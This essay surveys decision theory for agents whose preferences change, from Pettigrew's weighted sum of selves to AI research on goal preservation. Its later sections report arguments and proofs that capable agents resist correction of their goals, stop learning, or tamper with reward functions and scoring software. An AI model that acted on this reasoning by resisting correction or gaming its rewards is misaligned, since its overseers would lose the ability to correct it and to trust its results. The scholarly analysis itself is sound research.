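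Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that ordinary decision theory does not cover such choices. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. A big decision, in her sense, transforms the person who makes it and is hard to undo. The standard method evaluates options by a fixed set of preferences, but a big decision changes those preferences.

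L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) added that a person may be unable to know beforehand what the new life would be worth to her. Someone deciding whether to become a parent must assign a numerical value to being a parent to calculate an expected utility. She cannot do this if only parents can know what being a parent is like. According to Oxford University Press (2021), Paul argues that there may be no satisfactory reasons for making such a choice, at least on standard assumptions in decision theory.

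A person can be ignorant of an outcome's value without their values changing, as when someone tries an unfamiliar fruit. In the wall case, the agent's values change, but it knows on Monday exactly what it will want on Tuesday and how much, so only Ullmann-Margalit's problem arises.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Richard Pettigrew came to these questions after more than ten years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that he would have less time for his friends, which he would dislike. He had also seen friends who became parents come to value time with their children more than time with him and others. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a manuscript published as a book in 2019, Pettigrew (2018) proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She should then choose by combining their utilities.

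A state s, in his model, specifies both how the world is and what utility function each self has. Let Uᵢ(a, s) be the utility that self i assigns to doing a in that state, and let αᵢ be the weight of self i. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The combined utility is

U(a, s) = Σᵢ αᵢ × Uᵢ(a, s)

and the person should choose the act with the highest expected value of this sum:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s, if she does a) × U(a, s)

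The probabilities P come only from her present self. Pettigrew's reason is that all her selves want true beliefs, so none can complain if she uses her best current estimate, which already reflects what she knows about the others' opinions. Her selves have no comparable shared goal for their utilities, so a self whose utilities she left out would have a complaint.

Because each state of the world includes the agent's later utilities, she can be uncertain about what she will value, just as she can be uncertain about the weather. This suggests a reply to Paul. A prospective parent could use what other parents tell her to assign probabilities to the ways she might come to value parenthood. Paul responds that deciding this way would be inauthentic, because she would be relying on evidence about other people instead of her own understanding of the life she is choosing.

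The wall case has two selves, Monday's with a weight of w and Tuesday's with a weight of 1 − w. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent paints the wall whichever colour it then wants. If the agent pays, both selves want blue and value the result at 9. If it doesn't pay, Monday's self values the green wall at 0 and Tuesday's values it at 10.

Keep the goal: 9w + 9(1 − w) = 9

Let it change: 0w + 10(1 − w) = 10(1 − w)

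Keeping the goal is better when 9 > 10(1 − w), or when w > 0.1. Giving Monday's self only a fifth of the weight would therefore still make paying the better choice. This is because the two possible Tuesdays are almost equally good for the self that lives through them, while Monday's self gets nearly everything it wants from one and nothing from the other.

The threshold rises with the cost of keeping the goal. For a cost of c, keeping the goal is worth 10 − c, so the agent should pay when w > c/10. At a cost of 5, for example, the agent should pay only if Monday's self has more than half the weight. Equivalently, the agent should pay at most 10w. This limit is 10 when w is 1, as under current-goal evaluation, and 0 when w is 0, as under goal-of-the-time evaluation. Pettigrew's sum therefore includes both rules as extreme cases and also allows any weighting between them.

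Since the sum also covers past selves, the agent could still give Monday's self the weight w on Tuesday. If w is above one half, it will then paint the wall blue even after its goal has changed. Not paying the fee would be worth 10w, because only Monday's self wants a blue wall, and this exceeds 9 when w is above 0.9. An agent with w above 0.9 can save the fee and still get a blue wall, as McClennen's resolute agent does. Unlike the resolute agent, it doesn't act against its overall ranking on Tuesday, because that ranking still includes what it used to want.

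### Comparing and weighting the selves

Like goal-of-the-time evaluation, the calculation needs a common scale for the two selves. Pettigrew considers several ways to construct one, including the zero-one rule, which assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. This rule is simple, but it implies that someone with a passion for her work and someone who is mildly interested in everything have the same amount at stake.

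Another approach is to find a difference between outcomes that matters equally to every self and use it as a unit. In the wall case, the fee could be that unit. If losing it is equally bad for both selves, and each would give up ten times as much for its favourite colour, their 10s match. But if the agent also became more attached to money overnight, the fee would be an unreliable unit. Pettigrew also discusses matching intervals, a more flexible approach in which the difference used can vary between selves. Someone still has to judge that the differences matter equally, and that judgement can't come from the agent's choices alone.

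The weights also need to be justified. Counting every day equally would favor lasting goals over brief ones. If the agent had wanted blue on only one day and would want green on the next twenty, the blue self would have a weight of 1/21, too little to justify the fee. But someone who has just given up a lifelong ambition doesn't obviously have to keep pursuing it until her new wishes have lasted as long. Pettigrew's example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician, has lost that wish completely, and now receives offers from a band and a physics department on the same day.

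Pettigrew devotes the second half of the book to the weights. He examines the idea that people who benefit from others' sacrifices may owe them something. Similarly, a doctor who worked nights to pay for medical school might owe it to their younger self to give some weight to what that self wanted. He also discusses Parfit's proposal to give future selves less weight as their connections to the present self weaken. To the objection that this would leave a person open to exploitation, he replies that a person can be exploitable without being irrational. These arguments may justify giving one self more weight than another, but they don't determine how much more, and the verdict in the wall case depends on whether w is above or below 0.1.

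Another worry is that the sum favours adopting goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose paint of either colour has an added cost of 2, and the agent can choose for free to start wanting a green wall or a bare one. Keeping the blue goal is worth 7. Switching to green is worth 8 − 10w, so keeping blue wins when w, the weight on Monday's self, exceeds 0.1. Switching to a bare wall is worth 10 − 10w, because the agent saves the cost of paint, so keeping blue wins only when w exceeds 0.3. If the agent could also come to want the bare wall ten times as strongly, the threshold would be 0.93. Goldstein, who applies Pettigrew's sum to artificial agents, proposes penalising such "utility sweetening".

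Goals that are easy to satisfy aren't always bad to acquire. An opera lover who is moving to a remote village may be wise to lose some of her taste for opera. Summing preferences over time looks less plausible when the new goal betrays something the person cares about, as it would if the nobleman trained himself to enjoy being rich. The only thing in the sum that counts against such a change is the weight given to the selves who don't share the new goal.

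That safeguard is enough in one of Pettigrew's cases. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will probably love that child too much to exchange it for any other, so she could argue that she will be glad she did it. But she would presumably be just as glad of a child conceived later. Suppose her later selves value the child they have at 10 in either case, while her present self values the healthy child at 10 and the other at 2. If her present self has weight w, conceiving now is worth 10 − 8w and waiting is worth 10, so she should wait if w is greater than zero.

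Relying on later approval causes similar trouble in public policy. One test of whether an official may nudge people towards an option is whether those people approve afterwards. As Pettigrew explains in a later paper, Paul and Sunstein objected that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew uses the sum to look for a better test.

Pettigrew also concedes that the result of the sum can depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. A prospective parent might assign one utility to "becoming Sophie's parent", or separate utilities to being the parent of an introverted Sophie and an extroverted one. Her later selves will average over those possibilities using what they have learned, while she uses her present beliefs, so the two descriptions may lead to different choices. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes finely enough to include everything that any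 of her selves will ever care about. The problem doesn't arise in the wall case because the agent learns nothing overnight and knows how its utilities will change.

### Whether people foresee their own changes

A person needs to predict how her preferences will change in order to use Pettigrew's sum or to plan in any of the sophisticated ways economists have described. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found signs that people underestimate how much they will change. In six studies, they asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Participants reported how much they had changed in the past decade, predicted how much they would change in the next one, or did both. The researchers could then compare, for example, the change 30-year-olds predicted with the change 40-year-olds remembered.

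Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in future. This belief also affected how much they would pay for a concert. People offered $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others offered only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier play now. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes.

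Jarrett (2013) objected in *The "End of History Illusion" Illusion* that the main comparison relies on memories of past selves. The 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed, in which case the 30-year-olds' predictions could be accurate. A better study would record people's predictions and later measure how much they changed.

Berreby reported a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Someone can expect to change in general without expecting any particular change. If she has a 30% chance of changing her favourite food, and the same chance for her favourite music, hobby, friend and holiday, her best guess for each is that it will stay the same. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Looking back, she can count the changes that happened. Berreby noted that the comparison of past and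 predicted changes in personality avoids this objection, although it still depends on memory. SciTechDaily mentions another explanation, that people are merely reluctant to predict what they can't know. It also quotes the psychologist Leaf Van Boven, who pointed out that people don't hold the same belief about others.

The study therefore shows that people remember more change than they expect, but it is weaker evidence that their expectations are wrong. If they do underestimate change, the effect on their choices depends on how they evaluate the future. Someone who judges by her current goals will do too little to protect them. For example, an agent with a one in five chance of losing its wish for blue declines to pay the fee because it puts the chance at one in twenty. Someone who judges by the goals she will have at the time will spend too much on what she wants today, as the people who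 offered $129 for a concert may have done.

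## 2008 to 2021: the claim that rational agents protect their goals, and its formal tests

Pettigrew's sum leaves open how much weight an agent should give to what it wants now. Writers on artificial intelligence have mostly given the present goal all the weight. They wanted to predict what a very capable machine would do if it could rewrite itself, and several concluded that it would usually keep its goal unchanged.

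The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 conference paper that he posted online beforehand (Omohundro, 2007). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these drives is to keep the system's utility function as it is.

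### Omohundro's argument

A chess program that finds a faster way to search for moves will play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve its own software. But a rewrite that accidentally altered its goal could make everything it did afterwards worse by its present standards. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. It then works against what it used to want. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the milder example of a robot that wants only to win at chess. It would resist being made to want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

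The argument has four premises:

- The system chooses whatever it expects to do best by the goal it has now.
- Later, it will act on whatever goal it has then.
- By its present goal, a future in which it works for that goal is nearly always better than one in which it works for another.
- It can now influence which goal it will have.

The system will therefore act to keep its goal unless the losses from doing so outweigh the gains. The agent in the wall case reasons the same way when it makes a sophisticated choice and pays the fee. McClennen's resolute agent is an exception to the second premise, because it paints the wall blue after it has stopped wanting to.

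Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Omohundro supports it with the expected utility theorem. He takes this theorem to show that others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, as the dean exploits the academic whose preferences form a cycle. A system that could inspect its own design would look for such faults and remove them before anyone exploited them.

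This is a reason for the system to have an orderly ranking at each moment, but it doesn't settle which date's ranking the system should use when the ranking itself may change. In the wall case, an agent that judges outcomes by the goal it will have at the time also has an orderly ranking every day, and it also turns down the trader who offers to swap its paint back and forth. Omohundro says in the talk that "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility", but "your utility" could mean the agent's utility function today or the one it will have later. He means today's, since he judges a change of goal from the system's "current perspective", but the risk of exploitation doesn't show that today's is the right one to use.

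### Bostrom's version and its exceptions

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave essentially the same argument as Omohundro, as part of what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence or acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom counted keeping one's final goals among these aims and called it goal-content integrity. He noted that the argument doesn't apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely revise as it learns. He made the same case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

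Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom points out that he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants. So Bostrom's argument is mainly a prediction about capable agents, and he leaves aside whether their goals are reasonable.

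He considers goal-content integrity more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself onto another machine may have no reason to protect the original, provided the copy has the same goal. Similarly, the agent in the wall case would expect the same result if it switched itself off on Monday night and left behind a robot whose goal was a blue wall, so it would have no reason to stay on.

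Keeping a goal is often not enough to make people act on it. An essay on Bostrom's idea, published by IEET (an institute that studies emerging technologies), gives the example of smokers who want to quit and set up incentives and restrictions to make sure they do. The essay suggests that artificial agents are unlikely to suffer from weakness of will, so they will only need to preserve their goals. If so, they fit Omohundro's second premise better than people do.

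Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, such as when an agent has a goal about its own goals. Omohundro's example is an agent whose utility function counts how long its stored utility function is zero. The agent best maximises this count by overwriting the stored function with zero. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion.

An agent can also lose more by storing a goal than it can expect to gain from having it. Suppose the wall agent also has detailed wishes about the colour of a boat, and a 1 in 100 chance of ever owning one. If following those wishes would be worth 10 once it owned a boat, storing them is worth 0.1 on average. If the storage uses resources worth 0.2, the agent would do better to delete the wishes.

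In the remaining exceptions, other agents may reward an agent for having a certain goal, punish it for lacking one, or refuse to deal with it unless they can see that it wants to keep its word. Omohundro's 2013 article describes a bankrupt system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

Bostrom acknowledges that people often seem happy to let their goals drift. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which involve acquiring the new goal. In either case she is pursuing something she wants now. That may be true of many parents, but it doesn't explain why someone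 with neither wish might still count her future love for the child as a reason to have it.

### The present goal as the test for a new one

The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the plainest version of the argument for the first premise in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to two philosophers who thought that a superintelligent machine would reflect on its goals and drop the harmful ones. He imagines a machine whose goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing goals. Since it still has its original goal, it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the original goal will usually lead to more.

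The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more basic measure, and then to pursue that.

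This reply has the same weakness as describing outcomes so finely that any set of choices fits one stable ranking. If any agent that abandons a goal is said never to have had it, no behaviour could count against the claim that agents keep their goals. Testing the claim requires specifying the goal before seeing what the agent does, and separately specifying how the agent uses that goal to judge the future.

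### When changing a goal serves it

Häggström also describes a case in which the paperclip machine applies its own test and changes its goal. A more powerful machine captures it and can read its source code. If the paperclip machine refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the machine adopts the new goal.

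Häggström notes that it would do so under either classical form of decision theory, whether it judged acts by what they cause or by what they are evidence for. Under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach, the answer seems to be different. The theory's supporters developed it partly to protect agents from blackmail, since there is little point in threatening someone known to refuse.

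Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) also study friendlier bargains, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They argue that a machine smart enough to see the advantages of having different goals may adopt those goals, so in some environments its goals will depend on its intelligence.

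In their simplest example, a machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it nicely. Suppose the machine gets 8 if she is nice and it keeps the reward, 5 if she is nice and it pays her, and 2 if she is mean. Once she has been nice, it does better by not paying. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the machine gets 2. Now suppose the machine adds a penalty of 4 for breaking a promise to its utility function, and lets Alice see the change. Cheating is then worth 8 − 4 = 4 and paying is worth 5, so it will pay. Alice foresees this and is nice, so the machine gets 5, which is better than 2 by its original utility function.

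Concern for its reputation might make the machine honest without any change of goal, but Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to change goals makes a reputation less valuable. A machine that cheats Alice can later win back the trust of others by changing its goals, so people have less reason to expect it to protect its reputation.

Miller and colleagues think three conditions account for most such changes to a machine's utility function: the machine expects to do better by its old function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its new function. A machine so powerful that it can ignore everyone else would keep its goal. At the other extreme, they imagine thousands of equally powerful machines competing for scarce resources. Each gives up a little of its original goal whenever this makes others treat it slightly better, until all of them have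 nearly the same goals. This scenario comes from a fictional story, and they offer it as a possibility.

In the story, the machine that originally wanted paperclips now cares about people, and it searches its own code for anything its earlier self might have planted to change it back. It changed its goal once for good reasons, and it protects the new goal by the same reasoning.

These bargains are exceptions to the claim that agents keep their goals, but they don't support evaluating the future by a later goal, because the machine uses its current goal to decide whether to change that goal. An agent that can keep to a plan may not need such bargains. If Alice could see that the machine was resolute in McClennen's sense, the machine could promise her the reward and later give it to her without changing its utility function.

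### A model in which the agent picks its next goal

Everitt and colleagues' 2016 model specifies the goal in advance and varies how the agent uses it. At each step, the agent acts in the world and chooses its next utility function, which can be its current one. Every utility function assigns each history a value between 0 and 1.

One of their examples is a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text window. Its designer gives it a utility function equal to the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. But the window has a bug that lets the program replace this function with one that is always 1 by typing a certain command. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future.

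A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The three agents in the model differ in which utility function they use for later steps and which policy they expect to follow.

| Agent | How it values later steps | Policy it expects to follow later |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal of the time | Its present one |
| Ignorant | By its current goal | Its present one |
| Realistic | By its current goal | Whichever one it will have by then |

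Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each. They showed that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a function that assigns 1 to everything. Since no utility can exceed 1, and the discount factor γ makes each later step count for less, the most that any future can be worth is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that switches to the constant function immediately and never switches back gets exactly this amount (10 when γ = 0.9), whatever it does in the world. The chess program therefore types the command. After that, it has no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only goals are to survive and to stop anyone from restoring its old function. The result still holds if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts its later behaviour.

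The proof treats a value of 1 from the constant function as equal to a value of 1 from the chess function. Evaluating outcomes by the goal the agent has at the time always requires a common scale like this, which the proof sets by giving every function the same range.

According to the theorem about ignorant agents, a change of goal makes no difference to the value they calculate. If two policies make the same moves but choose different utility functions at one step, an ignorant agent predicts the same future from both, because it expects its present policy to choose all its later moves. It also judges that future by the same utility function, so it gives both policies the same value.

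By the theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by u₁, then at every step the agent actually reaches, its current policy chooses an action that is also optimal by u₁. The proof goes step by step. The first action is optimal because the first policy is. Now suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would act badly, by u₁, after some observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so this successor has a lower expected value than the first policy. The agent also correctly predicts that the successor would control its later actions, so it takes the loss into account and rejects that successor. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

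A realistic chess program therefore does not change its utility function, because it predicts that if it typed the command, its later self would accept any move and win fewer games.

### The three agents and the wall

In the wall case, paying the fee corresponds to choosing the blue function for Tuesday, and paying nothing corresponds to choosing the green one.

| Agent | Expected value of paying | Expected value of not paying | Monday's choice | Value of the result by the blue function |
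|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 | Pays nothing | 0 |
| Ignorant | 9 | 10 | Pays nothing | 0 |
| Realistic | 9 | 0 | Pays | 9 |

The ignorant agent makes the naive choice, and the realistic agent makes the sophisticated one. Under the theorem, the ignorant agent would be indifferent to changing its goal if keeping it were free, but the fee gives it a reason to let the goal change. It calculates the same numbers as the hedonistic agent. Both agents get a green wall, but only the hedonistic agent expects it.

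Unlike Strotz's consumer, the realistic agent can choose what its later self will want. Peleg and Yaari found that a sophisticated plan may not exist when later selves have different tastes. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent always has an optimal policy, and that at least one optimal policy never modifies the agent. The agent can keep its utility function, so it doesn't have to plan around a later self with different goals.

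This depends partly on the constant discount factor γ. The weekend consumer, whose discount factor varies, keeps the same utility function but still abandons her plans. If she could change her own preferences on Friday, she would lock in the relative weights she gives Saturday and Sunday at that point. So if she judged by her current preferences, she would have a reason to change her future ones.

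### What a realistic agent may still change

Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's policies "essentially non-modifying". The agent may rewrite itself in any way that leaves its behaviour as good by its first utility function. It might adopt code that reaches the same decisions faster, or it might adopt a different goal. For example, if blue and green are the only paints, an agent that wants a blue wall could switch to wanting any colour but green and would still paint the wall blue. The theorem therefore limits how the agent's behaviour can change, but doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps its original goal.

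The same applies if the agent precommits by removing the green paint and then lets its goal change, because it will still paint the wall blue.

The theorem also does not restrict what a successor would do in situations the agent never brings about. A realistic agent could adopt a policy of ruining the wall if it ever bought a tin of red paint, as long as the policy never leads it to buy one.

Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 the weaker result that some optimal policy makes no changes. His proof didn't rule out other optimal policies that make harmful changes. The result also holds for ignorant agents, which see no difference between keeping a goal and losing it.

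The realistic agent isn't always what a designer would want. If the designer made a mistake in the first utility function, the agent will resist correction. If the agent learns what people value by updating its utility function, it has an incentive to stop learning, because the updates would make it pursue something else. The theorem also covers only the agent's own utility function, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software to make it report wins the program hasn't earned.

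### Agents that ignore the change on purpose

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues returned to the problem in the more practical setting of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to get as much reward as possible. A program called the reward function calculates that reward. The agent may be able to influence this program, and its users may want to update it.

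An agent that maximises whatever reward it will actually receive has a reason to tamper with the program, much like the hedonistic agent. One remedy is to have the agent predict the outcomes of different plans and score them by its current reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls this solution elegant and traces it to several earlier papers, including Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

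An agent that uses its current reward function can handle future changes to that function in two ways. The realistic agent takes into account that it will act differently after a change, while the ignorant agent chooses as if it would go on pursuing its current reward. Everitt and colleagues compare the two in a small grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct it if the agent walks past. The grid also has two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them.

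| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and allows for changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores changes | Doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes to its reward function does what the user wants because it has no reason to take extra steps to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues explain this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it cares about. For the agent that allows for changes, the chain runs from today's action to tomorrow's reward function, then to tomorrow's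 action, and then to results that today's function scores. The agent that ignores changes plans as if it controlled tomorrow's action directly. This breaks the chain, so it has no reason to protect or alter its reward function.

A missing chain proves that the agent has no such reason, but a complete one shows only that it may. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that if an agent that takes possible changes into account has any reason to influence its reward function, that reason is to preserve the function. They count the function as preserved if the later version recommends only behaviour that is also best by the current one.

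That claim depends on three assumptions about the reward function. It must be private, meaning it has no direct effect on the world. It must be uninformative, so the agent can't learn from it how the world will develop. And it must be state-based, so it scores the state of the world and ignores which reward function the agent has. The 2016 theorems made similar assumptions. Together, these assumptions exclude the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom had allowed.

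| Reason to change a goal | Assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Others will trust, pay or spare an agent with a different goal | The function is private |
| Storing the goal takes up resources | The function is private |
| The agent wants to have a certain goal | The function is state-based |
| The user's reaction to a change would reveal useful facts | The function is uninformative |

The examples of Miller and colleagues break the assumption of privacy, so the proofs don't refute them. The reward-tampering paper also notes that an agent might change a visible reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, and predicts that real systems will often not fully meet the assumptions.

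In 2016, Everitt and colleagues treated the ignorant agent's indifference as a fault because the agent might damage itself by accident. In the later paper, this indifference is useful because it lets users correct the agent. They conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Existing learning methods may already differ in this respect. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions it goes on to take, may take changes into account, while Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from now on, may ignore them.

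An agent can ignore a coming change to its goal without believing anything false. As the 2016 paper notes, it could know that its goal will change and still choose as if it wouldn't. But a wall agent built this way would decline to pay 1 for a blue wall even though it knows it will otherwise get a green one, which is a poor choice of means to the goal it has on Monday. Such an agent shows that a capable system needn't protect its goal, but the agent isn't means-rational.

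Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. One kind tries to maximise the reward function the user intends. It doesn't know that function, so it treats the user's instructions as evidence of what that function is. In the wall case, this agent would want whichever colour the owner wanted. If the owner asked for green, the agent would update its belief about what the owner wanted and keep its goal, just as an agent that wants the wall to match the sofa would switch to green paint on seeing that the sofa is green.

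Under similar assumptions, an agent with this design has only one reason to influence the user's instructions, which is to make them more informative, but it might do that by interrogating the user forcefully. It may also dismiss a correction it should accept if its assumptions about how instructions relate to wishes are wrong.

### The standard of success in the proofs

Everitt and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. They judge harm by the agent's first utility function, u₁, which they assume captures what the designers want. They define an agent's performance as the total utility it can expect, as measured by u₁. The realistic agent maximises this total by definition, and they call its good performance "nearly tautological".

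A designer who wants blue walls has good reason to use this standard. But someone who measured performance by the goal the agent has at each step would rank the hedonistic agent first, and the proof would be just as short. The theorems show what follows from each way of valuing the future. They don't show, and weren't meant to show, that a rational agent must value the future by its current goal.

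The reward-tampering paper describes the choice between current and later reward functions as a choice of what the agent maximises. On this description, the choice of which function to use is part of what the agent wants, and means-rationality cannot settle it any more than it can settle whether to want blue or green.

Häggström's argument that an agent thinking about a new goal has only its present one to judge by does not seem to fill the gap. The hedonistic agent also has a criterion at that moment, which is how highly it will rate its situation later. Häggström could reply that a high later rating is the agent's real goal, which it never gives up. Miller and colleagues similarly conclude that when a machine manipulates its own measure of success, its designers were mistaken about its goal. If so, the hedonistic agent does protect its goal, but that goal was never to have a blue wall.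 The claim that rational agents keep their goals is then true of this agent but gives no reason to expect it to pay the fee on Monday.

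## 2023 to 2026: how likely goal preservation is when the goal is unknown

The proofs about self-modifying agents assume a particular goal. Bostrom's broader thesis predicts what a wide range of agents will do even when nobody knows what they want. Gallow tests this prediction in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by drawing an agent's desires at random and asking how often the agent would choose to keep them.

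Bostrom infers that agents will probably pursue whatever would help them achieve their goals. Gallow thinks this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Some people have suggested to him that such costs will be low for a superintelligent machine. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the machine's desires.

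### Drawing desires at random

Gallow represents an agent's desires by a function D, which assigns a number to every possible world, meaning every way that things as a whole could turn out. D works as a utility function, and a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The value of each world is a random draw that meets three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
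- A world's value is as likely to be above μ by a given amount as below it by that amount.
- The draws are independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

An act counts as favoured if the agent's chance of choosing it from n available acts is greater than 1/n.

Gallow's Proposition 1 is that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions make the first more rational than the second, and infinitely many do the reverse. So no goal-preserving act is best for every possible goal. In his example, an agent has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button changes its desire back. If the agent refused to let its desire change, it could never press the left button,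 but if it allowed the change, it could press the left button every other turn.

Proposition 1 doesn't refute Bostrom, who claims only that goal preservation is likely. Proposition 3, which concerns likelihood, says that in a single choice, random desires are exactly as likely to favour act A over act B as B over A. The difference between the two expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent draws, each distributed symmetrically around the same average, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Any bias towards keeping one's desires must therefore come from the agent's later choices.

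### How a later choice creates the bias

In Gallow's example, an agent first decides whether to change its desires and then chooses between two prizes, a and b. He stipulates that the agent would prefer a after the change. The agent knows this and makes a sophisticated choice, so it expects to get a if it changes its desires.

Suppose agents care only about the prize and have random desires. Half of them will prefer a and be indifferent to the change, because they will get a anyway. The other half will prefer b and want to keep their desires.

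Gallow thinks a realistic model should also let the agent care about which desires it has. There are then four worlds, each with its own random value:

| | Gets a | Gets b |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its desires | D(keep, a) | D(keep, b) |
| Changes its desires | D(change, a) | Unreachable, because the changed agent takes a |

If the agent keeps its desires, it will get whichever prize it likes better, so it compares D(change, a) with the larger of D(keep, a) and D(keep, b). Because this compares one draw with the better of two, Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If all the draws come from the same distribution, each of the three reachable worlds is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the agent keeps its desires is two in three.

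The bias toward keeping the old desires depends on how the agent expects its later self to choose. A resolute agent could change its desires and still take b as planned. It could then reach all four worlds, two by keeping its desires and two by changing them, and the chance of keeping them would fall to one half. Uncertainty about the new desires strengthens the bias. If the changed agent were equally likely to take either prize, changing would be worth the average of two draws, which is less likely than a single draw to be the highest value available. With normally distributed draws, the chance of keeping the old desires rises from 67% to about 70%. This is an instance of Gallow's Proposition 4, that an agent with normally distributed desires is more likely to choose an act the less that act leaves to chance.

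The model also assumes that the agent evaluates its options by its current goals, because D represents what the agent wants when it makes the first choice. An agent that wants its later self to be satisfied, whatever that self wants, is only one of many possible draws of D.

### Likelier than chance

A bias in this sense can be small. Gallow points out that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

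Goal preservation can also be favoured and still be unlikely. Suppose an agent can keep its desires or replace them with any of nine others, each of which would lead it to a known prize. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two draws, and each replacement gives it a single draw, so there are eleven reachable worlds. If the draws all come from the same distribution, the chance that the agent keeps its desires is 2/11, or about 18%. Keeping them counts as favoured because 18% is well above the one in ten expected if all ten options were equally likely, but the agent will still change its desires more than four times in five.

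This result relies on the independence condition, which treats getting prize *a* with one set of desires and getting it with another as unrelated outcomes. When Gallow posted *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper, in 2023, readers questioned the condition because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly. If worlds with the same prize had exactly the same value, the agent would have no reason to prefer any of the nine replacements. The 18% comes from agents that care as much about which desires they have as about which prize they get.

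*Instrumental Divergence* also assigns no probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. Gallow expects the bias to appear in very many of them, but he can't say how many. In the comments on his draft, he adds that the bias is against having one's desires changed. An agent that dies no longer has its desires, but they haven't been changed, so the result doesn't show that an agent will try to survive.

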